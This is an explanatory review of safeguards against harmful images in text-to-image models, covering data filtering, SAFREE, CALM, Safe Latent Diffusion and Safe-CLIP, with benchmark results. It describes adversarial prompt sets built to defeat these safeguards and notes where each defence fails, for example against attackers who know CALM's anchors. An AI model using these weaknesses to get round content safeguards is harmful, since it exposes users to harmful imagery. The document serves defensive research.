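# Category-specific and general-purpose safeguards against harmful images in text-to-image models

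## How text-to-image models work and where safeguards act

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, FLUX and the image generator inside ChatGPT are among the best known. Developers train these models on millions or billions of captioned images, many of them from the web, and some of those images are pornographic, violent, hateful or copyrighted. The models can therefore produce similar pictures, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Companies and academic researchers have built many safeguards against this. Some target one kind of harm, while others have to cover every kind. What a safeguard can do depends on how the model makes a picture and where in that process the safeguard acts.

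### From prompt to picture

Generation starts with the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of neural-network layers, so that "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The image-making network uses these vectors throughout generation via cross-attention, which links each region of the picture to the relevant words.

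The model generates an image from random noise. During training, the developer adds a known amount of noise to a captioned image and feeds the result to the network together with the caption's vectors. The network predicts the noise, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. After enough examples at every noise level, the network can estimate which part of a noisy image is noise.

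To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise it predicts, a process called denoising. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, put the usual number of steps at around 50. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The overall composition forms in the early steps and fine detail in the later ones. A safeguard can therefore change the whole picture if it intervenes at the very start, but after that it has to revise content that is already there.

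One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a method that DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). During training the developer blanks out the caption for a random share of the examples, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each denoising step the model makes both predictions and combines them:

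guided prediction = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy image at that step, c stands for the prompt's vectors, ε(z) is the unconditional prediction (without the prompt), ε(z, c) is the conditional prediction (with the prompt), and s is the guidance weight. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. If the two predictions for some element of the image are 0.2 and 0.3, a weight of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z), with s = 1 + w. Raising the weight increases fidelity but reduces variety.

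The difference in the brackets is a direction, and it can be computed for any text, not only the user's prompt. If a description of violence replaces the prompt, the same subtraction gives a direction toward violent images, and a safeguard can steer generation the opposite way. Much of the work on safety guidance builds on this observation.

Some current models differ from this recipe. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX still work step by step, but they use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Some unified systems have no external text encoder (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026, *No Safe Dose*), so a safeguard that edits the encoder's output can't be used with them.

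### Six places to intervene

- **Training data:** the developer removes harmful images before training, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.
- **Prompt filter:** a keyword list or classifier checks the request and can refuse it before generation begins.
- **Text vectors:** the safeguard alters the encoder's output or adds a trained vector, leaving the user's words as they were.
- **Denoising:** safety guidance pushes the predictions away from harmful content while the picture forms.
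- **Model weights:** concept erasure edits or retrains the network so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.
- **Image filter:** a classifier inspects the finished picture and withholds it if it looks harmful.

Some systems use several of these. *InGuard* (2026) grades a prompt from its text vectors, modifies the vectors of risky prompts, and checks an estimate of the final image partway through denoising. When it stops a request at that point, it skips at least half of the denoising steps.

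Removing unsafe images from the training data reduces harmful output but does not eliminate it. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly on collections of up to about 8 million images that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then generated 10,000 pictures from each version, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit harm. With 9.6% unsafe training images, a safety classifier flagged 26.4% of the output. With none, it still flagged 16.6%. Some unsafe images could have slipped past the filter, so the researchers also discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the figure only fell to 13.6%. Swapping in a text encoder with safety training brought it down to 9.6%. The researchers infer, largely by ruling out other explanations, that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. The exact rate depends on the classifier,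 but all four flagged a substantial share of the 16.6% model's output, from about 9% to 19%. Later training can also undo some of the gain. Fine-tuning the 16.6% model on an entirely safe set of attractive pictures raised its rate to 25.3%.

Prompt filters have a different weakness, which is that prompts without harmful words can still produce harmful images. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts written by real users that were likely to lead to inappropriate images. An automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, as measured by an image classifier. The researchers describe this classifier as conservative, meaning it also flags some harmless images.

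Who controls the model matters as much as the quality of the safeguard. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the prompt filter, the guidance or the image filter. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) gives this as a reason to edit the weights. A company that hosts the model controls all of these safeguards and can combine them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtering of the training data, a language-model check that refuses requests before they reach the image model, a monitor that examines incoming text and images, and a final check on the output. In OpenAI's test with deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers, returned a safe picture 77.0% of the time. The system blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% produced violating images that no layer caught. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card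 for a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### Harms of different kinds

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and grouped the prohibited content by the problem it causes. Pornography, violence, disturbing material and illegal activities offend users. Copyright infringement creates legal liability for companies. Politically sensitive content provokes public controversy.

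These groups place different demands on a safeguard. Nudity is visible in the image, but whether a cartoon character infringes copyright depends on who owns it and who gave permission, which the image doesn't show. The political category depends partly on who is pictured, since Zhang and colleagues define it to include any image of a political leader or public official, even an ordinary official portrait. Their keyword filter gives a rough idea of the practical difference. About 20 words were enough for most of the offensive categories, and a single keyword caught roughly 90% of the prompts for bloody content, but the filter needed 202 names for political figures, 198 for cartoon characters and 440 for logos. These last three lists are also open-ended in a way the offensive-content lists are not, because new characters and politicians keep appearing.

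Among the offensive categories, Friedrich and colleagues found that output of nudity and sexual content rose closely with the share of unsafe training images (a rank correlation of 0.96), while hate and self-harm showed no significant relation. They suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas humiliation or hatred depends on how a viewer interprets a scene made of ordinary elements. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from seven training conditions and one family of models, but it fits their advice to filter training data strictly for visually concrete harms and to use other means for the rest.

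Researchers do not agree on a list of harms. Schramowski and colleagues' prompt collection, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), has seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four deliberately broad categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) to avoid fragmenting its defence too much. Zhang and colleagues use six categories with fourteen subcategories. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues) lists 44 categories under 12 headings, including fairness across gender, age and race, which the other lists leave out.

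| Taxonomy | Size | Political content | Copyright | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (Schramowski and colleagues) | 7 categories | Absent | Absent | Own category |
| PromptGuard (Yuan and colleagues) | 4 categories | Own category | Absent | Part of violence |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 categories, 14 subcategories | Own category | Own category | No category of its own |
| T2ISafety (Li and colleagues) | 12 headings, 44 categories | Public figures, under privacy | Under privacy | Not among the 12 headings |
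| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | 9 reported categories | Own category | Not reported separately | Own category |

A safeguard can do well on "all categories" of I2P without having been tested on trademarks or images of presidents. The boundaries within a category also vary. Schramowski and colleagues note that ideas of what is inappropriate differ between cultures, and that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings.

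### How researchers measure safeguards, and on which models

The basic measure is the harmful rate, the share of test prompts or images that a classifier or a person judges harmful. It is also called the unsafe ratio, risk ratio or attack success rate, but not all papers count the same thing. Schramowski and colleagues count harmful images, while Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt and count the prompt if either one is harmful, which gives higher numbers. If each image independently had a 30% chance of being harmful, 51% of prompts would count as harmful.

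A safeguard that returned a grey square for every prompt would have a harmful rate of zero, so researchers also measure how safeguards affect the images produced from harmless prompts. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images as encoded by an image-recognition network, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. The CLIP score measures how closely CLIP's vector for an image matches its vector for the prompt, and a higher value means a better match. The meaning of an FID value depends on the reference set. Zhang and colleagues use images from the same model without the safeguard, so their FID measures how far the safeguard has shifted ordinary output. All of these measures have faults, some serious enough to change which safeguard looks best.

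Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022 and very old for this field. Yuan and colleagues built PromptGuard on version 1.4, and Zhang and colleagues ran all nine of their defence methods on it. Using a common model makes papers easier to compare, but newer models often have different text encoders and image networks, and follow complicated prompts better. They also appear to produce more harmful content when prompted for it. Across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, Friedrich and colleagues found that the unsafe share of output rose by about six percentage points a year. They consider greater capability and realism a plausible cause, along with differences in company policy. Some of the safeguards discussed below have been tested on newer models, and those results deserve more weight than the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results for anyone choosing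 a defence today.

### One safeguard or several

A category-specific safeguard is a defence designed, trained or switched on for one harm category. A general-purpose safeguard is a single defence that works the same way on every category it is supposed to cover. The labels describe how people use a technique more than the technique itself. Concept erasure, for example, can remove nudity alone or many concepts together. The safety guidance of Schramowski and colleagues is general-purpose in its standard form because it steers every picture away from one phrase listing 20 unwanted things, from hate to cruelty. A user could make it category-specific by cutting the phrase down to "nudity", without changing the code.

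Disputes about whether one safeguard is enough often run together three questions:

- **Can one mechanism serve every harm?** A technique might work on each harm in turn, with separate training or settings each time.
- **Can one trained safeguard cover every harm at once?** Here a single set of weights, vectors or settings has to hold up across all the categories.
- **Do several partial safeguards add up?** Running together, they might cover everything that each one covers alone, or they might leave gaps and interfere with one another.

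PromptGuard is category-specific in training and general-purpose in use. It relies on soft prompts, which are trained vectors added to the user's prompt that do not correspond to any word. Yuan and colleagues train a separate soft prompt for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content) and attach all four to every prompt. They argue that the categories differ so much in meaning that training a single soft prompt on all of them would pull it in conflicting directions and exhaust its capacity. PromptGuard's results are therefore evidence mainly about whether one mechanism can work across categories and whether separately trained safeguards work when combined. They do not show how well a single jointly trained safeguard could perform.

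## Do different harms share one structure inside the model?

Researchers can check whether different harms correspond to different directions in the text encoder's vector space, as PromptGuard's developers expected. If violence, nudity and hate occupy much the same part of that space, a developer could find that part once and remove it from every prompt. If they are scattered, the developer would have to remove a large part of the space, and harmless prompts would lose some of their meaning too.

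### How SAFREE removes an unsafe subspace

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used safeguard of this kind that needs no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity, and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. All the weighted sums of these vectors form a subspace (a line for one vector, a plane for two, and so on), which SAFREE treats as the unsafe part of the text space.

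Any prompt vector p is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If C is the matrix whose columns are the phrase vectors, then P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ picks out the inside part, and subtracting it leaves

(I − P)p

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Suppose text vectors had three dimensions and a harmless prompt had the vector p = (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). Its squared length is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.99. If the unsafe subspace is the first axis, the projection leaves (0, 0.5, 0.7), which has about 75% of the original squared length. If the subspace covers the first two axes, only (0, 0, 0.7) remains, or about 49%. Every direction that a developer adds to the unsafe subspace can cost harmless prompts a little more.

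SAFREE limits this damage by projecting only some of the tokens. It leaves out each token in turn, averages the others, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe subspace. SAFREE projects a token's vector if leaving that token out puts the distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, which means the token was moving the prompt toward the unwanted concept. A second projection keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's own tokens, so that the image network doesn't receive an input unlike any real prompt.

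SAFREE uses the edited vectors only at the start of denoising. It sets the number of steps to 10 · sigmoid(1 − similarity), where similarity is the cosine between the vectors before and after projection. This gives five steps when the projection changes nothing and seven when it rotates the vectors by 90 degrees. During those steps, SAFREE also weakens some of the coarse, low-frequency features in the latent image.

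When targeting nudity, SAFREE cut the rate of harmful outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 83.1% to 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell and from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion, two sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. All the harmful-image tests in the paper concern nudity, so they show that the mechanism works for one harm. A smaller test on video covered five harms. With the generator CogVideoX-5B, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual content, but only from 80.1% to 59.0% for violence and from 73.3% to 64.4% for racism. Yoon and colleagues also warn that prompts that imply harm, or build up to it step by step, can still get through.

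### Seven harms in the text encoder

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested the assumption behind such methods. They had ChatGPT write 30 words or short phrases for each of the seven I2P categories, such as "bullying", "smuggling" and "armed conflict". Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder turned each of the 210 terms into a single 768-dimensional vector. The researchers then asked whether an unsafe subspace could have both coverage and selectivity. Coverage means that the subspace captures harmful meanings, including ones the developer didn't list. Selectivity means that removing the subspace leaves harmless meanings intact.

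To assess coverage, the researchers fitted a subspace to each unsafe category and measured the principal angles between categories. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Small angles mean that the two categories vary along similar directions. The researchers also measured the angles between unrelated harmless topics and between groups of dog breeds, which are related. The angles between unsafe categories were much closer to those between unrelated topics than to those between groups of dog breeds.

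A companion measure of overlap equals 1 when two subspaces coincide and averages about 0.01 for random subspaces of the sizes used here. The unsafe categories scored 0.028, the unrelated topics 0.021 and the dog breeds 0.076. Even the dog breeds overlap little, so the comparison matters more than the absolute scores. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, likewise found that SAFREE-style safety directions for different harms cross or oppose one another.

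The subspace for a single category also depends on which words the developer lists. Park and colleagues fitted it twice, using separate samples of the same category's terms. The two versions overlapped by 0.342 with five terms per sample, 0.563 with ten and 0.646 with twenty. Park and colleagues describe the samples as disjoint, but 30 terms cannot supply two disjoint samples of 20, so some detail is missing from the description of the largest case. Harmless categories showed a similar pattern, with slightly higher overlaps.

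The most direct test of coverage held out one category at a time. The researchers fitted a subspace U to the other six and computed the held-out transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = coverage of the held-out category by U / coverage of the other six by U

Coverage is the average share of a term's squared length that lies inside U. If coverage were 80% for the six categories used to fit U and 40% for the seventh, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace covers a new harm as well as the familiar ones. The ratio for the held-out category stayed well below 1, and adding more directions to U did not close the gap. Some shortfall is inevitable because U is fitted to the terms in the denominator. New words from the six familiar categories would probably also score below 1, so the shortfall overstates the effect of moving to a new category.

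An obvious response is to remove a larger subspace. The size needed depends on the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses. If four directions each carry a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is four; if one of them dominates, it is closer to one. Each category of 30 terms had an effective rank of around 22, and the pooled set of 210 terms had 187. Both are close to the maximum possible, which is 29 for a category and 209 for the pooled set. The terms are therefore not concentrated in a few shared directions, but this does not establish that harm itself has 187 dimensions, since a longer list could have produced a higher number.

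Selectivity suffers because harmful and harmless meanings lie close together. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones, such as "waterfall" or "notebook". It caught 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out of training, but it also flagged 27.0% of safety-adjacent terms, compared with 3.4% of other harmless ones. The safety-adjacent lists cover combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery, and include terms such as "sparring", "war memorial" and "wound care".

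The researchers then projected an unsafe subspace out of all these vectors. They measured how much each vector turned and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, but safety-adjacent terms changed more than other harmless terms. Removing more directions made the damage worse and eventually affected ordinary vocabulary too. The general pattern held for a T5 encoder and for the larger CLIP-type encoder in SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Choosing the size of the subspace is therefore a trade-off, because a small one misses many harms and a large one damages harmless prompts.

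### Does the trade-off show up in pictures?

Distances between word vectors matter only if they affect images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because it reports results for SAFREE run on one category at a time and on all seven I2P categories together. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, for each category, the 60 prompts that an automatic scorer rated most toxic. A vision-language model judged the pictures. The safety rate is the share of pictures in which the harm is absent or only partly present and the subject is still recognisable.

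| Safety rate (%) | No safeguard | SAFREE, one category at a time | SAFREE, all seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| Violence | 36.7 | 73.3 | 48.3 |
| Self-harm | 43.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Shocking | 15.0 | 81.7 | 25.0 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Hate | 25.0 | 43.3 | 25.0 |
| Average | 35.0 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

The average fell by 12.6 points, which Kil and colleagues attribute largely to more pictures losing their subject. That fits the prediction that wider removal destroys more of the prompt. But the loss is concentrated in shocking content, violence and hate. Protection against sexual content held up, and results for illegal activity and harassment improved by three prompts each, which could be chance.

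The prediction also fails for a different kind of safeguard. The strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' safety guidance, which does not change the text vectors, did slightly better when it covered all seven harms (44.3%) than when it covered one at a time (39.5%). Both figures are low, but they suggest that how much effectiveness a safeguard loses by covering more harms depends on where and how it intervenes.

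### Why one direction can detect harm but not remove it

Park and colleagues' classifier catches 94.5% of harms with a single linear boundary, which seems to contradict their other findings that harms have little in common.

Suppose each of the seven harms shifts a prompt's representation along its own direction, and the seven directions are perpendicular, so the harms share nothing. A detector can still measure every prompt along the sum of the seven directions, and any of the harms will raise the reading. But removing that summed direction from a violent prompt removes only one seventh, or about 14%, of the squared length of the violent shift. The rest can still shape the picture.

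An experiment by Friedrich and colleagues fits this explanation. They averaged the text vectors of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones separately, took the difference between the averages as an "unsafe direction", and projected it out during generation. They tested this on their model trained on filtered data, using 256 prompts with 16 random starting points each. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%.

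This check also fills a gap in Park and colleagues' analysis. They subtracted each category's average vector before computing the angles between categories, which would hide any shift common to all unsafe terms. Friedrich and colleagues looked for such a shift and found that removing it did not help. But they tested only one direction, on a different encoder (T5-Gemma), so a subspace with several dimensions might have worked better.

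Kil and colleagues' safeguard decides when to intervene by comparing the denoising direction with one broad average for the whole harm category. It then decides how to change the picture using narrower groups, such as blood, weapons and physical fighting within violence, each with a safe alternative. Replacing these groups with one average per category lowered the mean safety rate from 73.6% to 67.6%. The drop was 11.6 points for self-harm and zero for sexual content. This suggests that even a single category can be too varied for one steering direction, although one direction works well for some categories.

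### CALM: moving a prompt toward a harmless counterpart

Park and colleagues propose a safeguard called CALM (Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation). It determines where to move the prompt rather than what to delete, and it works in four steps.

1. **Build matched pairs.** For each of the seven categories, a language model writes 30 unsafe terms and a harmless counterpart for each. "Overdose" goes with "medicine", "shooting" with "photography" and "charred body" with "burnt toast". The researchers used these pairs, which they call anchors, without editing them.
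2. **Route the prompt.** CALM measures whether the prompt's vector is more similar to each unsafe term than to its counterpart. It combines the 30 differences into one score per category, with the largest counting most, and activates at most three categories with positive scores. If none is positive, it leaves the generation unchanged.
3. **Correct the text vectors.** For each active category, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and harmless anchors into one direction, q. A token vector h has to satisfy q·h ≤ −0.05‖h‖, which puts it slightly on the harmless side. If it doesn't, CALM makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. A vector of length 1 with a component of 0.10 along q would lose 0.15 times q and keep everything else.
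4. **Correct the denoising.** During the first 30% of the steps, CALM makes one noise prediction from the category's unsafe anchors and one from their counterparts, and treats the difference as an unsafe direction. Where the picture is moving that way, CALM subtracts that part of the movement, with a cap on the size of the correction.

In the third step, CALM removes slightly more along q than an ordinary projection would. It is selective because it acts along at most three directions, and only on the tokens that need it. But it averages each category's 30 pairs into one direction, which makes it less local than its name suggests. Kil and colleagues' experiment with narrower groups suggests that this averaging could be a weakness for varied categories like self-harm.

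### Results

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM cut the harmful rate on Ring-A-Bell from 79.7% to 7.6%, while SAFREE cut it to 27.8%. On MMA-Diffusion, CALM cut the rate from 96.2% to 18.2%, and SAFREE cut it to 60.3%. SAFREE combined with a second method equalled CALM on Ring-A-Bell but not on MMA-Diffusion. On ordinary prompts, CALM lowered the CLIP score only from 0.312 to 0.309 and barely changed FID. It increased the time to generate an image from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds. A nudity detector scored all the harmful rates here, so they don't measure other harms.

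The evidence on several harms comes from 379 I2P prompts. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, checked each picture for all seven categories of harm and counted even weak or ambiguous signs as harmful. CALM reduced the mean unsafe rate across categories from 0.378 to 0.159, the lowest of the methods compared. With a second judge, Gemma 3, CALM still came first but was about level with a version of safety guidance combined with another method. The reduction therefore looks solid, but the size of CALM's lead over the best rival depends on the judge.

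Park and colleagues also applied CALM to four newer models by passing the same anchors through each model's own text encoder. They used Ring-A-Bell again, so this test also concerns nudity.

| Harmful rate on Ring-A-Bell (%) | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6 | 30.4 | 24.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0 | 32.9 | 19.0 |

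CALM did best on every model, but on FLUX.1 more than four in ten prompts still produced nudity. It also weakened the match between prompt and image more on some of these models than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score, which measures that match, fell from 0.311 to 0.286 on FLUX.1 and from 0.324 to 0.296 on SANA1.5. The researchers call these results preliminary and do not claim that the method is safe on every architecture.

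An ablation that switched off or changed parts of CALM, run on three random samples of 30 prompts, gives some idea of why the method works. Projecting out one pooled unsafe subspace left a harmful rate of 45.6%, compared with 6.7% for full CALM. The rate was 28.9% without the text correction and 10.0% without the denoising correction, so the text correction contributes more to the reduction.

The result for routing is less clear. When the researchers raised the limit from three categories to all seven, the harmful rate stayed at 6.7%, a related toxicity measure rose from 0.123 to 0.134, and the CLIP score fell from 0.268 to 0.263. They take this as support for activating only a few categories, but the differences are about the size of the variation between samples or smaller. The prompts also came from the nudity benchmarks, where choosing the right category gains little. Routing might matter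 more for prompts about boxing or surgery, which this test did not include. The ablation does support switching from deleting a pooled subspace to moving toward harmless counterparts.

The exact wording of the anchors seems to matter less. CALM worked about as well with a quarter of the pairs, and lists from two other language models gave broadly similar results, although the harmful rate on MMA-Diffusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.3% across lists.

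### Could a trained general-purpose safeguard do better?

Park and colleagues' analysis is a strong argument against deleting one fixed linear subspace from every prompt, but a much weaker one against general-purpose safeguards. A projection applies the same matrix to every vector, but a trained neural network with a single set of weights can respond differently in different regions of the space, moving violent prompts one way and sexual prompts another. The angles between linear subspaces don't rule this out.

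Safe-CLIP (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) is a safeguard of this sort. It is a CLIP encoder retrained on a large synthetic set of safe and unsafe captions and images to redirect unsafe content while preserving the structure of the rest of its vector space. Park and colleagues compared it with CALM on 20 harm categories from ViSU, the dataset that accompanies Safe-CLIP. The average unsafe rate was 32.0% without a safeguard, 20.5% with SAFREE, 11.5% with CALM and 9.0% with Safe-CLIP.

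Safe-CLIP had an advantage because its training data came from the same dataset, and with 200 images per method, its lead over CALM was five images. Still, its single trained encoder covered 20 categories at least as well as the routed method. Safe-CLIP was far weaker against deliberate attacks, with a harmful rate of 58.2% on Ring-A-Bell.

Friedrich and colleagues provide separate evidence that Safe-CLIP's training helps. With filtered training data, their image model had an unsafe rate of 9.6% when it used Safe-CLIP as its encoder and 14.7% when it used ordinary CLIP, which has the same architecture. Removing a single direction from an encoder's output did not help in their other experiment, so what Safe-CLIP learned is probably more complicated than a single direction. However, they trained the image network with each encoder from the start, which takes much more work than adding a safeguard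 to a finished model.

Trained encoders also face a version of the selectivity problem. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeR-CLIP* that earlier methods damaged CLIP's general abilities by forcing each unsafe concept toward one predefined safe target. Redirecting each concept to the closest safe meaning instead recovered up to 8.0% in accuracy on tasks CLIP had not been trained for. This resembles the idea behind CALM's matched pairs and suggests that the choice of safe target matters whether or not the safeguard involves training.

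Park and colleagues describe CALM as one layer of protection among several. They expect optimised attack prompts to remain difficult to block, especially if the attacker knows the anchors and routing thresholds, and they acknowledge that both the anchors and the automatic judge may be culturally biased. Their geometric analysis uses isolated words and short phrases. It is unknown whether trademarks or politicians' faces, which I2P leaves out, fit the same geometric pattern.

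Their analysis stops at the text encoder, so they suggest studying the image network's internal representations next. *SafeRoPE* describes one attempt for the type of transformer that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use. It traces unsafe content to a limited set of attention heads (the components that link words to parts of the picture) and builds a separate unsafe subspace in each. Subspaces may therefore still be useful inside the generator, provided the safeguard uses many small ones instead of one for everything.

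## Steering generation away from one harm or several at once

Safety guidance requires a developer to choose the text that defines what to steer away from. The text can describe one harm or list all of them, and for sexual content this choice can determine whether the safeguard works or mostly fails.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Schramowski and colleagues, needs no training or separate classifier. The text encoder encodes SLD's default list of 20 keywords as a single prompt, S, so SLD gets one safety direction for the whole list.

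1. **Predict the noise three times.** The network makes one prediction without any prompt, ε(z), one with the user's prompt, ε(z, p), and one with the harmful list, ε(z, S).
2. **Decide where to act.** SLD corrects an element of the latent only if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) is below a threshold λ.
3. **Compute the correction.** For those elements, γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]. The bracket is the direction toward the harmful list. The strength μ is the size of the gap from step 2 multiplied by a large scale s_S, with a cap at 1. Everywhere else γ is zero.
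4. **Subtract it from the ordinary guidance.** This gives

guided prediction = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

(The printed formula for μ takes the larger of 1 and the scaled gap, but the accompanying text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.)

In the earlier guidance example, the network predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with one, and a weight of 7 gave 0.9. If the network predicts 0.25 with the harmful list, a full correction subtracts 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 from the prompt's difference of 0.1 before the weight is applied, which gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.55. The gap between 0.3 and 0.25 is also 0.05, which is below the threshold only in the strongest of SLD's four settings, so the other three would not correct this element.

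Two more parameters control the timing. SLD makes no corrections during a warm-up period, so that the composition of the picture can form. A momentum term adds a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the current correction where they have kept the same direction.

| SLD setting | Warm-up steps | Scale s_S | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | 39% |
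| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

For nudity, the researchers found that the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings added progressively more clothing. The 9% of images flagged at the Max setting is roughly the rate at which the classifiers flag harmless images by mistake, so it is hard to say how many harmful images remained.

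At the Max setting, a threshold of 1 lets nearly every element through, and μ reaches its cap as soon as the gap exceeds 0.0002. If we ignore momentum, the formula reduces to ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)]. SLD then pushes every picture away from the list by the full amount, including harmless pictures, such as those of giraffes. The main experiments on merging harm categories use this setting.

SLD can only steer away from things the model can recognise, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. This advice conflicts somewhat with the case for strict filtering.

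### Changing the keywords

Xiang and colleagues, in *When Safety Collides*, tested how the keyword list affects SLD's performance. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark written for video generators, and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the default list. They used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to evaluate the images from the sexual prompts and Q16, a general classifier for offensive images, to evaluate the rest.

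| Keywords given to SLD | Harmful rate, sexual prompts (%) | Harmful rate, violent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no safeguard) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

With only the sexual keywords, SLD removed nearly all the nudity. With the full stock list, which includes those keywords, almost half of the sexual prompts still produced nudity. Adding only the hate keywords to the sexual ones weakened SLD's effect on nudity slightly. (The paper reports the fall from the baseline for that pair as 64.1 points, but the difference between its rates is 61.4.) Merging categories weakened protection against violence much less than protection against nudity, raising the harmful rate from 6.2% to 13.6%.

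The researchers call this harmful conflict and distinguish two forms. In one, the safety direction for the wrong category fails to help or makes things worse. In the other, merging categories weakens the direction that would have helped.

The evidence that steering in the wrong direction produces more harmful images is weak. It comes mostly from the hate keywords, which raised the rate of harmful images on sexual prompts by 5.2 points, or 26 prompts out of 500. A longer keyword list raised it by 0.2 points, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly. On violent prompts, every mismatched list lowered the rate, some by a lot.

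The finding that merging weakens the safeguard is much better supported. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with only the seven category names as keywords, with 42 more detailed keywords, with SAFREE (the text-projection safeguard) in place of SLD, and on Stable Diffusion 3.

| Harmful rate (%) | Sexual: no safeguard | Sexual: matching list | Sexual: all categories | Violence: no safeguard | Violence: matching list | Violence: all categories |
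|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, stock list | 67.2 | 3.2 | 48.8 | 52.8 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
| SLD, category names | 67.2 | 12.2 | 42.9 | 52.8 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| SLD, 42 keywords | 67.2 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 52.8 | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 32.6 | 63.0 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 24.0 |

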